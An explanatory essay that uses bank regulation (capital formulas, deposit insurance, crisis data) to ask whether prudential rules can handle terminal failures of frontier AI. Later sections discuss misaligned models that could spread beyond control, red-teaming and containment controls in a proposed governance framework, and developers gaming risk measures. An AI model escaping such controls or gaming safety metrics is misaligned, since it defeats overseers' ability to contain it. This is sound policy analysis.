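# What bank regulation assumes about surviving and learning from failure, and whether the assumption holds for AI

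## Why bank regulators accept that banks fail

Prudential regulation is the rules and supervision that keep financial firms, and the financial system as a whole, able to bear losses. For banks, it includes minimum capital levels, deposit insurance, legal powers to take over a failing bank, and officials who examine banks while they are still healthy. Some banks still fail from time to time, and regulators say openly that banks should be able to fail, as long as everyone else can absorb the failure and learn from it.

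That proviso contains two assumptions that matter to anyone who wants to regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them) the way banks are regulated. The survival assumption is that someone outside the failure remains to absorb the losses and carry on. The learning assumption is that failures yield information that makes later failures rarer or milder. Both are so ordinary in banking that they are easy to overlook, but neither would hold for a technology whose worst failure left nobody to absorb the losses or learn from them.

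### A small bank in numbers

A bank's balance sheet has two sides. One side shows what the bank owns and the other shows where the money for it came from. They always add up to the same total, because whatever the bank does not owe to somebody else belongs to its owners. Here is an invented bank, in millions of pounds:

| What the bank owns | | Where the money came from | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | Deposits | 80 |
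| Government bonds | 30 | Long-term debt | 15 |
| Loans | 60 | Capital | 5 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to the owners and takes losses first. The owners' 5 is invested in bonds and loans along with the money the bank borrowed, rather than set aside as cash. Capital is what would remain if the bank sold everything at its stated value and repaid the 95 it owes.

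Suppose borrowers default on loans worth 3. Assets fall to 97, the bank still owes 95, and capital shrinks to 2. The owners are poorer and nobody else has lost anything. If the defaults come to 7, the bank has assets of 93 against debts of 95. It is insolvent: the capital is gone and the creditors are 2 short. The proportions are realistic. Sam Woods, then Britain's chief banking supervisor, told a City of London audience in October 2023 that a loss of 5% on the banking system's assets would wipe out its capital. (Regulators set the minimum with formulas that weigh assets by their riskiness.)

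A bank can also fail through a run, because depositors can ask for their money today while loans are repaid over years. Bankers call this arrangement maturity transformation, and it is a large part of what makes a bank useful. Suppose interest rates have risen, so that bonds the bank bought for 30 would now sell for only 24, although its accounts still show them at 30. If a quarter of the deposits, 20, then leave in a day, the bank pays out its 10 of cash and raises the other 10 by selling bonds recorded at 12.5. It must now record a loss of 2.5, which halves its capital. The remaining bonds carry another 3.5 of unrecorded loss, more than the 2.5 of capital left. Depositors who work this out have good reason to withdraw their money too, and their withdrawals make the bank fail.

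Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank with many technology companies among its depositors, failed in much this way in March 2023. It had bet heavily on interest rates, sold securities at a loss to meet withdrawals, and then tried and failed to raise new capital. *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) puts the withdrawals on 9 March alone at $42 billion, nearly a quarter of the bank's deposits. About 90% of the bank's deposits were uninsured.

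Credit Suisse failed the same month, even though on paper it had plenty of capital and cash. In Woods's account, it failed because investors no longer believed it could make sustainable profits, and depositors left. He doubted that different rules on banks' holdings of liquid assets would have saved either bank, because such rules make runs less likely but a bank that does maturity transformation can still suffer one.

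Public authorities plan for banks to fail, which they don't do for many other kinds of company. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2023), the part of the Bank of England that supervises British banks, explains that a failed bank can leave its customers unable to make payments, and that smaller companies may lose lending that capital markets cannot easily replace. By law, the authority must promote the safety and soundness of the firms it regulates, chiefly by seeking to avoid harm to financial stability, including harm from a firm's failure.

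### Failure as a policy

Even so, regulators do not promise that banks will survive. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) is the international benchmark for their work. Supervisors and central bankers from more than 90 jurisdictions endorsed its 29 principles, and the IMF and the World Bank use them to assess countries. The committee's *Introduction to the Core Principles* (2024) states that supervision "cannot, and should not, provide an assurance that banks will not fail". This wording acknowledges limits on what examiners can see and do, and "should not" implies that the assurance would be a mistake even if supervisors could honour it.

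In Britain, too, the regulator's general duties do not oblige it to ensure that no firm fails, as Parliament made clear in a section it added in 2012 to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. The Prudential Regulation Authority therefore tells banks that it does not seek to run a "zero-failure regime". Professional Adviser's *Banking regulator still expecting failures in new regime* reported that Andrew Bailey, the authority's first head, used nearly the same phrase before it opened in 2013. He was speaking only a few years after the worst banking crisis in decades, when a promise of no more failures would have been popular.

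Regulators accept bank failures partly because preventing them all would be too costly. Woods saw only two ways to do it. Regulators could ban nearly all risk-taking by banks, which would cut off much of the economy's credit, or the state could bail out every bank that got into trouble. The usual objection to bailouts is moral hazard, meaning that owners and creditors who expect a rescue take bigger risks, which makes the next crisis more likely. On this view, an occasional failure even does some good, though only for the banks that survive, by reminding their owners and creditors that their own money is at stake.

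Regulators want bank failures to be orderly. In an orderly failure, the bank's owners lose their investment and some of its creditors may take losses, but customers keep essential services, perhaps through another bank.

### The firm, the financial system and society

Regulators accept that individual banks fail, but they do not accept the failure of the financial system, for which Woods professed "zero appetite". They have no policy for the failure of the society around it, because the rest of bank regulation assumes that there will still be a government, courts, taxpayers and a working economy.

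The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision comes close to stating this. One chapter of its principles sets out preconditions that supervision depends on but supervisors mostly do not control. They include sound fiscal and monetary policy, business law that courts consistently enforce, independent judges, competent auditors, secure payment systems and public statistics. The chapter also calls for a legal framework for resolution (the process by which an authority takes over a failing bank, allocates its losses and keeps its essential services running) and a public safety net, which may commit public money. A country without most of these could not let a bank fail in an orderly way.

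The bank failures of 2023 show how much depends on the institutions that survive. When SVB's British arm failed, many small companies risked missing payroll on the Monday, until HSBC bought the bank. When Credit Suisse failed, its rival UBS took it over. Laeven and Valencia report that the Swiss National Bank lent 168 billion francs in emergency support, around 20% of Swiss GDP, and that the state added a guarantee of 9 billion. Woods counted both cases as successes for the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, because neither caused a systemic crisis or left taxpayers with the losses. He had helped to run the regime he was judging, and nobody can test his further claim that without the reforms either failure could have brought down the global system. Even on his account, the failures were tolerable because larger institutions were still working and could step in.

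The same documents also assume that regulators will learn from failures. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision revised its principles in 2024 partly in light of country assessments since 2012, and it expects each later revision to turn some of the practices it now recommends into minimum requirements. This does not show that regulators do learn from failures, but the standards assume that someone will be there to revise them again.

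### What systemic crises have cost

Systemic crises happen even though regulators have no tolerance for them. Laeven and Valencia count 164 (including borderline cases) between 1970 and 2025, thirteen more than in their previous edition. Most countries have had at least one, and Argentina has had four.

For an episode to enter the database, two conditions normally have to hold. The banking system must show significant distress, such as runs, losses or liquidations, and the government must intervene on a significant scale. Significant intervention means at least three of these six measures:

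- deposit freezes or bank holidays (temporary closures)
- significant nationalisations
- spending of at least 3% of GDP on restructuring banks
- emergency liquidity of at least 5% of deposits and liabilities to non-residents
- significant guarantees on banks' debts
- purchases of bank assets worth at least 5% of GDP

Very severe losses can count as a systemic crisis without the second condition, for instance when banks holding a fifth of the system's assets close. The two economists acknowledge that the thresholds are matters of judgement. By their test, neither the United States nor Switzerland had a systemic crisis in 2023, although Swiss liquidity support reached 4.5% of the banking system's liabilities, not far below the threshold.

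The typical costs look like this:

| Median across crises | High-income countries | Low- and middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Gross fiscal cost, % of GDP | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Output loss over four years, % of one year's trend GDP | 31.8 | 10.8 |
| Non-performing loans at their peak, % of all loans | 11.1 | 30.0 |

The fiscal cost is what governments spent on rescuing and restructuring banks, before subtracting any money they recovered. The output loss is the gap between actual GDP and its earlier trend, added up over the first four years of the crisis. For the median crisis in a rich country, it is nearly four months of national output. Laeven and Valencia warn that this figure includes the effects of every other shock in those years and depends on how the trend is estimated, so the banks shouldn't be blamed for all of it. Several of the most recent crises in their data, for example,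 followed the fall in oil prices that began in late 2014.

These losses are heavy even with that discount, but a functioning state can pay a bill of 7% of GDP by borrowing and taxing over many years, and about two-thirds of the crises ended in less than five years. This history is the basis for treating bank failure as something to manage, since the second level, the financial system, has failed well over a hundred times without the third level failing.

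The 164 survived crises are evidence about banking crises, but they provide very little evidence about whether failures of some other technology would be survivable. To measure an output loss, the economists need GDP figures from before and after the crisis. To date a crisis's end, they look for two consecutive years of growth in output and, where figures exist, credit. A disaster that left nobody to compile these figures could not appear in their tables. This hardly matters for banking, since nobody supposes that a crisis of that kind is missing from the list.

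### Survivable and terminal failures

A failure is survivable if it leaves institutions able to absorb the loss, compensate victims and change the rules, and terminal if it leaves none that can. Human extinction and a permanent loss of human control would both be terminal.

Lebanon's banking collapse in 2019 is close to the limit of the first definition. The authorities then froze deposits, and Laeven and Valencia cite an IMF estimate of about $70 billion in financial-sector losses, more than three times the country's GDP in 2022. No government could cover a loss that large from its own revenue within a few years. Lebanon still had courts, a central bank and foreign lenders, however, and depositors could press their claims. Compensation after a survivable failure may be partial and very late, but there is still someone to claim it from, unlike after a terminal failure.

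The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a closely related distinction in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to cope with it, while a terminal one destroys its targets or cripples them irreversibly. He called risks that are both global and terminal existential risks, where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He listed major global recessions as endurable, but added that endurable does not mean acceptable.

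In his scheme, the same event can be endurable or terminal depending on whose fate one considers. A conventional world war would be endurable for humanity but terminal for many of the people caught in it. Similarly, the banking system endures when a failed bank is liquidated. One could describe all bank regulation as a way of making sure that whatever fails is part of something larger that survives, which is impossible when nothing larger exists.

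Bostrom argues that people cannot manage existential risks by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience. Attitudes and institutions for managing danger developed in response to epidemics, earthquakes, wars and industrial accidents, which have happened many times. Each of those disasters, however terrible, left most of humanity able to learn from it, which an existential disaster would not. Managing existential risks therefore requires foresight and a willingness to pay for prevention before any disaster has shown the need for it. Bostrom also warns that institutions built on experience with other risks may not work for these, and that markets may supply too little protection because everyone benefits from avoiding extinction, whether or not they paid for it.

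The argument rules out learning from the terminal event itself, but still allows learning from smaller events of the same kind. Bostrom notes in a footnote that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a species-destroying one. He thought that most of the serious existential risks had no such precedent, and his later essay *Existential Risk* describes the new, man-made dangers as "threats we have no track record of surviving". It is therefore an open question how far near misses (events that did little harm but showed a path to much greater harm) can substitute for a track record, and the answer probably differs from one technology to the next.

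Scholars dispute whether an AI failure could end humanity. Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways it might happen, while the sociologist Steve Fuller, in an essay for the technology-ethics institute IEET, thought the loss of a large part of humanity much more likely than the loss of all of it. The comparison with banking does not depend on who is right, because it concerns only what each instrument of bank regulation would still be good for if one failure could be the last.

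The answer need not be the same for every instrument. Bostrom wrote that we cannot "necessarily" rely on inherited institutions, which leaves room for some of them to carry over. Four questions help to sort them:

1. When does the instrument act: before a failure, during it or afterwards?
2. Who must still exist for it to work?
3. Which past failures does it need as data?
4. What is left of it if the failure is terminal?

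The policy of orderly failure mainly takes effect once a bank is failing. It needs a buyer or creditors who can take the loss, with a central bank and a state behind them. The policy improves with use, as when Woods drew lessons from 2023 about measuring interest-rate risk and about depositors' access to their money after a collapse. If a failure left no buyer, creditors or state, the policy could not work. But the Prudential Regulation Authority also expects the banks it would allow to fail to maintain a certain level of resilience against failing. Resilience acts earlier and depends less on survivors, and in a bank it begins with capital.

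## Bank capital and the one-in-a-thousand-years standard

Under international rules, a bank's capital should be enough to cover its losses on lending in all but one year in a thousand. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) gives the formula behind this standard and the reasoning for it. IRB stands for "internal ratings-based", an approach in which a bank, with its supervisor's approval, puts its own estimates of how risky its borrowers are into a formula that regulators supply.

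### From an average year to a very bad one

The calculation starts with three estimates for each loan. The probability of default (PD) is the share of similar borrowers that default in an average year. The loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt that the bank fails to recover from a borrower that defaults. The exposure is the amount the borrower owes at that point. Together they give the expected loss:

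expected loss = PD × LGD × exposure

A £100 loan to a company with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 45% has an expected loss of 45p a year. Banks treat this as a cost of doing business and cover it through the interest they charge and the provisions they make. Capital is for the years when losses are higher than that.

If borrowers defaulted independently, such years would be very rare. A bank with many thousands of small loans would see close to 1% of them default every year. Actual losses vary from year to year because borrowers share an economy, so the formula has to use the default rate in a year that is very bad for everyone. The Basel Committee obtained this rate from a model by the economist Robert Merton and an extension of that model by Oldrich Vasicek.

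In Merton's model, a company defaults if its assets are worth less than it owes at the end of the year. Suppose that changes in asset values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The company defaults if the change in its asset value, X, falls below a threshold. The chance of this must equal the company's probability of default, PD, so the threshold is G(PD), where G converts a probability into the point on the bell curve that X has that probability of falling below. For a PD of 1%, the threshold is −2.33.

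Vasicek's extension splits each company's result into two parts:

X = √R × Y + √(1 − R) × Z

Y is the state of the economy, which is the same for every borrower, and Z is the borrower's own luck. R is the asset correlation, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move together.

Now set the economy at a level so bad that a worse one comes only once in a thousand years, which on the bell curve is −3.09, or −G(0.999). A borrower defaults in that year unless its own luck is good enough to make up for the economy. Rearranging the equation gives the probability of default in the bad year:

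stressed default rate = N[ (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ]

N reverses G and turns a position on the bell curve back into a probability. In a large portfolio of small loans, good and bad luck cancel out, so this probability is also the share of borrowers that default. The capital requirement per pound lent, K, is the loss in the bad year minus the expected loss, which the bank has already covered:

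K = LGD × stressed default rate − LGD × PD

Regulators set R themselves. For large companies it lies between 12% for the riskiest borrowers and 24% for the safest, on the reasoning that a weak company is more likely to fail for reasons of its own. The weighting between the two limits is exponential:

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

With a PD of 1%, w is 0.39 and R is about 19%. The rest is arithmetic:

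| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Default threshold, G(0.01) | −2.33 |
| Asset correlation, R | 19.3% |
| Stressed default rate | 14.0% |
| Loss in the bad year, at an LGD of 45% | 6.3% of the loan |
| Minus expected loss | 0.45% |
| Capital before the maturity adjustment | 5.9% |
| Capital for a loan with 2.5 years to run | 7.4% |

The last line adjusts for maturity, because a longer loan has more time to go bad. Even if the borrower does not default this year, its credit rating may fall and the loan may lose value. The full formula multiplies K by (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b), where M is the maturity in years and b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)². For a PD of 1%, b is 0.137. The multiplier is then 1 for a one-year loan and 1.26 at the standard maturity of 2.5 years, so the owners have to fund about £7.40 of this £100 loan.

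That figure comes mostly from correlation. With R at zero, the stressed default rate would equal the ordinary 1%, and the bank would need no capital for the loan. At 12% correlation the stressed rate is 9%, and at 24% it is nearly 18%. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, which contains the current rules, multiplies the correlation by 1.25 for loans to large financial institutions (at least $100 billion in assets) and to unregulated ones of any size. If the borrower in the example were a big bank, capital before the maturity adjustment would rise from 5.9% to 7.5%, purely because big banks tend to get into trouble at the same time as everyone else.

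### What 99.9% permits

The confidence level of 99.9% means that a bank should suffer losses greater than its capital once in a thousand years on average. The Basel Committee conceded that this might seem rather high. It chose the level because some of what then counted as capital absorbed losses less well than shareholders' money, and because banks would inevitably make errors in estimating the probability of default (PD) and loss given default (LGD). Part of the 99.9% is therefore an allowance for these problems, and the real standard is looser than one in a thousand years by an unknown amount. In the Basel II rules, the Committee also kept the option of multiplying the results by a scaling factor to keep total capital in the system roughly unchanged. The amount of capital required was therefore based partly on how much banks already had.

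The one-in-a-thousand-years figure covers only credit losses, so it doesn't forecast how often banks fail. Silicon Valley Bank failed because of interest-rate losses and a run, and the equations above include neither.

Regulators are unusually open, though, about the risk they accept under this standard. The committee wrote that the worst case one could imagine is a bank losing its whole loan portfolio in a year, and it judged that holding capital against this would be economically inefficient. For the loan in the example, before the maturity adjustment, the formula gives capital of about 9.5% for a standard of one failure in ten thousand years and about 17% for one in a million. With LGD fixed at 45%, capital and provisions worth 45% of the loans would cover all credit losses even if every borrower defaulted, but regulators have decided not to require that much.

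That decision is sensible if other banks survive. A thousand banks that each met the standard exactly would produce one failure in an average year, and the other 999 could take over its customers. (The model is less comforting than this if one takes it literally. Its only source of large losses is the state of the economy, so a thousand well-diversified banks lending to the same economy, each with exactly the required capital, would all become insolvent in the same year. The survivors would then have to be governments and central banks.)

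Suppose that any failure would end everything, and that an actor, such as a company developing frontier AI, met the same standard of a 0.1% chance of failure a year. The chance of getting through t years would be 0.999^t with one such actor and 0.999^(5t) with five independent ones.

| Period | One actor | Five independent actors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.990 | 0.951 |
| 100 years | 0.905 | 0.606 |
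| 1,000 years | 0.368 | 0.007 |

A one-in-1,000 annual risk of failure is a strict standard for a bank. If five actors each ran that risk of destroying humanity, humanity would have about a 60% chance of surviving a century. Raising that chance to 99% would require each actor to keep its risk to about one in 50,000 a year.

The table's figures depend on the risk staying constant, which is doubtful. The risk could fall if safety methods improve, or rise if the systems become more dangerous faster than the methods improve. If the dangerous period lasted only ten years, the chance of a terminal outcome would fall to 5%, which is still far more than any regulator would knowingly approve.

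The chance of survival also depends on whether the actors' failures are independent. Bank regulators worry about correlation because it can make many banks fail together. But if a single failure is enough to end everything, correlation lowers the total risk for a given risk per actor. Five actors that would all fail in the same circumstances are no more dangerous than one, so the chance of surviving the century rises back to 0.905. Correlation still does harm if it comes from a shared flaw that raises each actor's risk, such as an ineffective safety technique that they all use.

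### Where the numbers come from

A calculation like this is reliable only if the 0.1% is accurate. In banking, the inputs come from a long record of defaulted loans. Banks estimate the probability of default from their borrowers' past defaults, and the rules require at least five years of observations from at least one source. They estimate loss given default from what they recovered on earlier defaults, adjusting for downturns, when collateral tends to sell for less. Capital against fraud, failed computer systems and other operational losses can also depend on a bank's records of past losses.

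The correlations have a similar origin. For companies, the Basel Committee used time series of defaults collected by supervisors in the G10 group of rich countries, and found that correlation fell as PD rose. The evidence that correlation also rises with company size was less conclusive, so the adjustment for size rests partly on intuition. For mortgages, credit cards and other retail lending, the committee worked backwards from historical losses and the capital that large international banks had calculated for themselves, to find the correlations that would reproduce those figures in its own model. This gave correlations of 15% for mortgages and 4% for credit cards and similar loans.

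Frontier AI has no equivalent of a default rate or recovery rate for terminal failures, and no time series from which to infer how far one developer's failure depends on another's. The formula also relies on Vasicek's result, which needs a large number of small exposures so that individual luck averages out. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a single one might be enough to cause a terminal failure.

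### Estimating a rate when nothing has failed

Bank regulators have a method for loans with no record of default. Some portfolios, such as loans to governments or other banks, can go years without a default. The observed default rate is then zero, and putting that into the formula would give a capital requirement of zero, which no supervisor would consider prudent.

Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, proposed using the highest default rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record. Suppose that n borrowers each default with probability p, independently of one another. The chance that none of them defaults is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean record would be a remarkable stroke of luck. So choose a confidence level γ, such as 95%, and rule out every p for which the chance of a clean record is below 1 − γ. The largest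 value left is

p = 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/n)

Their example has 800 borrowers in three grades (100 in the best, 400 in the middle and 300 in the worst) and no defaults. For the best grade they pool all 800, on the cautious assumption that the best borrowers may be no safer than the worst. The upper bound on the best grade's default probability is then 0.09% at 50% confidence, 0.37% at 95% and 0.86% at 99.9%. The bound therefore varies almost tenfold with the confidence level, which cannot be determined from the data.

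According to Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, the method was by then well established, but banks and supervisors often debated which confidence level to use. He suggested starting instead from the assumption that all default rates are equally likely and updating it with the data. With 800 borrowers and no defaults, this gives an average estimate of 1/802, or about 0.12%. This approach needs no confidence level, but when the data contain no defaults, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption.

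Correlation weakens the evidence further, because a year without defaults may only mean that the borrowers' shared economy did well. For the 300 borrowers in the worst grade, Pluto and Tasche put the upper bound on the default probability at 0.99% with 95% confidence if defaults are independent. The bound rises to 2.78% with an asset correlation of 12%, the lowest in the Basel formula for large companies.

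Regulators accept this approach. The Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026) allows banks to use the upper bound of a PD estimate in the capital formula when the estimate is too unreliable. It also suggests that banks with too little data can pool records with one another, merge neighbouring grades, or use market prices and expert judgement as a check. Where outside support keeps default rates artificially low, as it may when the borrowers are themselves banks, a lender can count a fall to the lowest rating above default as a default, and so learn from near misses. Estimates must still be based on historical experience and not on judgement alone, but a bank whose own borrowers have never defaulted can usually find defaults among other lenders' borrowers.

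The same equation gives the amount of evidence needed to support the thousand-year standard for a technology with no failures. With p at 0.1% and γ at 95%, n is just under 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If a trial is one year of operation by one company, five companies would need about 600 years. The stricter target of one in 50,000 would require about 150,000 company-years.

If a trial meant a single use of a model, one could collect 3,000 trials in an afternoon. But the resulting bound would be 0.1% per use, which could still allow thousands of failures if millions of people each used the system once. A thousand copies of one model are also far from a thousand independent trials, because they share any flaw the model has.

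The difficulty is worse if failure is terminal. If the true failure rate is 0.1% per trial, the chance that at least one of 3,000 trials fails is about 95%, so the people running the test would very probably cause the disaster they hoped to rule out. A lender can run the experiment because each default costs it only some money. A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason that no terminal disaster could appear in the database of banking crises. Tests on smaller, survivable failures avoid both problems, but using them to estimate the rate of terminal failures requires knowing how the two are related.

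### Does more capital prevent crises?

Even in banking, where the data are good, it is debatable whether capital prevents disasters or mainly softens them. In *Bank Capital Redux*, Jordà, Richter and colleagues (2017) studied this question using banking-system balance sheets from 17 advanced economies between 1870 and 2015. They measured capital as a share of total assets, without risk weights. The average ratio fell from about 30% in the late nineteenth century to less than 10% after the Second World War, and has since stayed between roughly 5% and 10%. They used historical accounts to date systemic crises, which are periods when much of a banking system failed or needed rescue.

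They then estimated the probability that a crisis would begin in a given country and year, using the previous year's capital ratio and the growth of lending relative to GDP over the previous five years. They allowed for some countries being more prone to crises than others. Over the whole period, a banking system with two percentage points more capital was 0.34 percentage points more likely to have a crisis, a small difference given that crises began in about 5% of the years in the sample. After the war there was no clear relationship between capital and crises.

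Faster loan growth predicted crises better than the level of capital did, and in the post-war data so did heavy reliance on non-deposit funding. A model can be scored by how often it ranks a year before a crisis as riskier than a year that wasn't followed by one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A post-war model with only country effects scores 0.60. Adding loan growth raises the score to 0.74, and also adding the share of non-deposit funding raises it to 0.84. Adding the level of capital to the loan-growth model instead leaves the score at 0.74.

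None of this means that capital causes crises. Banks with riskier assets may choose to hold more capital, or markets may force them to, which would hide any protective effect. Jordà and colleagues tried to deal with this by controlling for house prices, bank share returns and economic volatility, by using market values, and by isolating changes in capital that came from past profits. Only the last of these made the relationship negative, and only very weakly. The result also concerns whole banking systems, while the 99.9% standard applies to individual banks. Jordà and colleagues cite other research in which capital did protect individual banks, especially small ones.

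Bank capital had a clearer effect after a crisis had begun. The economists compared recessions that accompanied a financial crisis with ordinary ones, and split the financial recessions by whether banks had entered them with above- or below-average capital. Five years on, output per person was about 9% lower than after an ordinary recession if capital had been low, but only about 3% lower if it had been high. The gap was small and uncertain in the first two years and became clear from the fourth. Lending also recovered faster in the better-capitalised systems, which may explain the difference. The comparison adjusted for growth, investment, inflation, interest rates and the balance of payments, but well-capitalised systems could have differed in other ways.

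Jordà and colleagues argue that there is still a case for capital regulation despite these findings, but that higher capital ratios should not create a false sense of security. The findings are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply capital requirements to terminal risks, because the benefit of capital in this long record appears mainly in the recovery, which a terminal failure does not allow.

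### Absorbing losses and having something to lose

Bank capital absorbs losses, and supervisors use it as a signal for when to step in. It also gives owners something to lose, which may make them more careful. Economists call this "skin in the game".

Loss absorption is useless against a terminal failure. Capital determines who bears a loss, which matters only if depositors are alive to spend their money and it still buys something. An AI company with ten times as much capital could compensate ten times as many victims of a survivable accident, which would be well worth having, but it would have nobody to compensate if no one survived.

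Making the people who choose the risks bear more of the losses looks more promising, because it works before a failure. In banking, the argument for this starts from limited liability. Shareholders keep all the gains from a successful gamble, but if it fails they lose at most what they put in, and creditors or the state bear the rest. A larger stake means shareholders bear more of the losses from the risks they choose.

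In a terminal failure, however, the owners would lose everything anyway, including their lives, so putting another billion of shareholders' money at stake would add practically nothing to their loss. Owners who believe that a project could kill them already have the strongest personal reason to be careful, though that reason doesn't reflect everybody else's losses. Those who don't believe it won't change course over money they don't expect to lose.

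The history of banking suggests that bankers and investors may well not see the danger during a boom, which could explain the weak link between capital and crises. Having more of their own money at stake would not make them more careful if they thought their bets were safe. In the data of Jordà and colleagues, bank shareholders typically enjoyed high returns before a crisis and then suffered heavy losses, even when their banks had above-average capital.

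Some of the incentive that capital requirements create for banks does carry over to AI companies. Owners with more at stake might spend more on preventing small, survivable failures, and if terminal failures have the same causes, the extra care would reduce both. A capital requirement that rose with measured risk would also make dangerous projects more expensive from the start, whatever the owners believed. Both effects are indirect, and the second needs a measure of risk that the companies cannot easily manipulate.

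### Mehta's safety buffers

Mehta (2026) tries to supply such a measure in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, which proposes adapting six mechanisms from the post-2008 bank rules to the AI systems that developers run inside their own companies for research, testing and production. He chose internal systems because companies often use their most capable models internally first, and because most regulation applies only when a product is released. The six mechanisms include shutdown plans and extra requirements for the most important companies, but the main one is a set of "safety buffers" that grow with three measures of risk.

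Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies the computing power used in training by two factors between 0 and 1:

ECAR = compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy depends on what the model can do without a human, and reach depends on how many users and other systems it can affect. Both are measured relative to the most extreme case in the industry.

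Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) is the total hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Hours count for less if the testers lack independence or have limited access to the model. The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) measures, from 0 to 1, how consistently the model behaves safely in response to hostile prompts, in unfamiliar conditions and during long tasks.

Mehta works through an invented case, Model X, an internal research agent with about 400 users. All the thresholds are illustrative.

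| Measure | Model X | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAR, cautious estimate | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ and above | Top risk tier |
| CRTH | 588 weighted hours | At least 1,000 | Too little testing |
| ARS | 0.62 | At least 0.75 | Not robust enough |

The company's best estimate of ECAR is 3.15 × 10²⁵, which would keep Model X out of the top tier. But the company has disclosed so little about the tools the model can use that the estimate has a wide range, and Mehta uses the top of it. This resembles the upper bound for loans without defaults, with the added benefit that companies can lower the bound by disclosing more. The testing figure is low because 1,200 of the 1,680 hours logged came from the company's own staff, and those hours count at only 30%.

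The three results together trigger controls. The company must restrict the model's network access, stop it from writing code into a pipeline that feeds production systems, freeze its user base and tools, and commission an independent evaluation. A developer cannot avoid these controls by testing less, because a low CRTH is enough to tighten them.

Mehta acknowledges that AI differs from banking in several ways. AI capability does not appear on a balance sheet, so auditors have no accounting identity to check. No market continually reprices a developer's risk the way a bank's lenders do. AI advances over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles take years, so regulators have less time to think. A central bank can flood the financial system with money, but Mehta writes that "no equivalent ex-post instrument exists" once a misaligned system spreads. He thinks this makes everything done beforehand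 matter more.

He expects companies to game the measures, as banks have gamed their risk weights by choosing favourable assumptions, so he proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits. He also raises the objection that ratios and tiers could look rigorous even where the conditions that make them work in banking are missing. He replies that the measures are a starting point for pilot exercises to test and correct. That is reasonable for a pilot, but it does not answer the objection for any government that adopts the thresholds before the exercises have taken place.

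The design measures autonomy and reach relative to the industry's most extreme system, which seems badly suited to terminal risk. A model's score falls when a competitor builds something more autonomous. Relative scores may help a regulator rank systems, but if a certain level of autonomy is dangerous in itself, an unchanged model would score lower while remaining just as dangerous.

These measures are also doubtful as buffers. Bank capital absorbs losses, which use it up while the bank keeps operating. Red-team hours and audits do not absorb the harm a model causes. Most of what Mehta calls buffers are preventive controls whose strictness depends on a risk score. He takes the risk weights from bank regulation but applies them to these controls instead of to capital. Restricting network access comes closest to a true buffer because it can contain a model that has already misbehaved, but it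 has to do so before the harm becomes terminal.

For this purpose, the change is an improvement, because restrictions on a model don't depend on creditors, buyers or taxpayers surviving its failure, and they can work even if the developer's owners see no danger. But the restrictions have no equivalent of the 99.9% standard. ECAR is measured in units of computing power, and the framework doesn't convert it, or the controls it triggers, into a probability of failure. Pilot exercises could show how quickly people respond to an incident and whether the isolation holds, but not whether a top-tier model with every control in place has a one-in-1,000 or a one-in-50,000 chance of terminal failure each year.

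## Deposit insurance and the survivors who pay for it

Deposit insurance is a promise that if a bank fails, somebody else will repay its depositors. Much of its value comes before any failure, because depositors who believe the promise have little reason to join a run. Capital alone cannot prevent runs, because even a bank that has lost nothing on its loans can fail if enough of its depositors expect it to.

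### Why a sound bank can suffer a run

The standard explanation is a model that the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983. Diamond (2007) works through it with small numbers in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*.

A hundred people have $1 each to invest. The only investment on offer is worth $1 if they cash it in early and $2 if they wait. A quarter of them will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Nobody can verify the need when it comes, so ordinary insurance against it is impossible.

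A bank can offer them a deal with a smaller gap between early and late payouts. It takes their $100, invests all of it, and promises $1.28 to each person who withdraws early and $1.813 to each person who waits. If 25 people withdraw early, the bank cashes in $32 of the investment to pay them. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, which gives each of the other 75 people $1.813.

Depositors receive $1.68 on average, against $1.75 for people who invest alone, but cautious people will accept the lower average. Diamond measures a person's satisfaction as 1 − 1/c, where c is the amount they can spend, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Expected satisfaction is 0.391 for a depositor and 0.375 for someone investing alone. By this measure, no other pair of payouts that the bank could afford would do better.

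The weakness is that the bank pays $1.28 to early withdrawers for something that fetches only $1 early. Each additional early withdrawal therefore reduces what is left for everyone else. If a fraction f of the depositors withdraw early, each person who waits gets

(1 − 1.28f) × 2 / (1 − f)

| Early withdrawals, out of 100 | Payout to each person who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.63 |
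| 56 | $1.29 |
| 60 | $1.16 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 78 | $0.01 |

If more than 56.25% of depositors are expected to withdraw, even someone who doesn't need the money does better by withdrawing too. With 60 people expected to withdraw, for example, that person would get $1.16 by waiting but can ask for $1.28 now. If all 100 do so, the bank owes $128 and can raise only $100. It can pay 78 people in full, which takes $99.84 and leaves 16 cents for the other 22.

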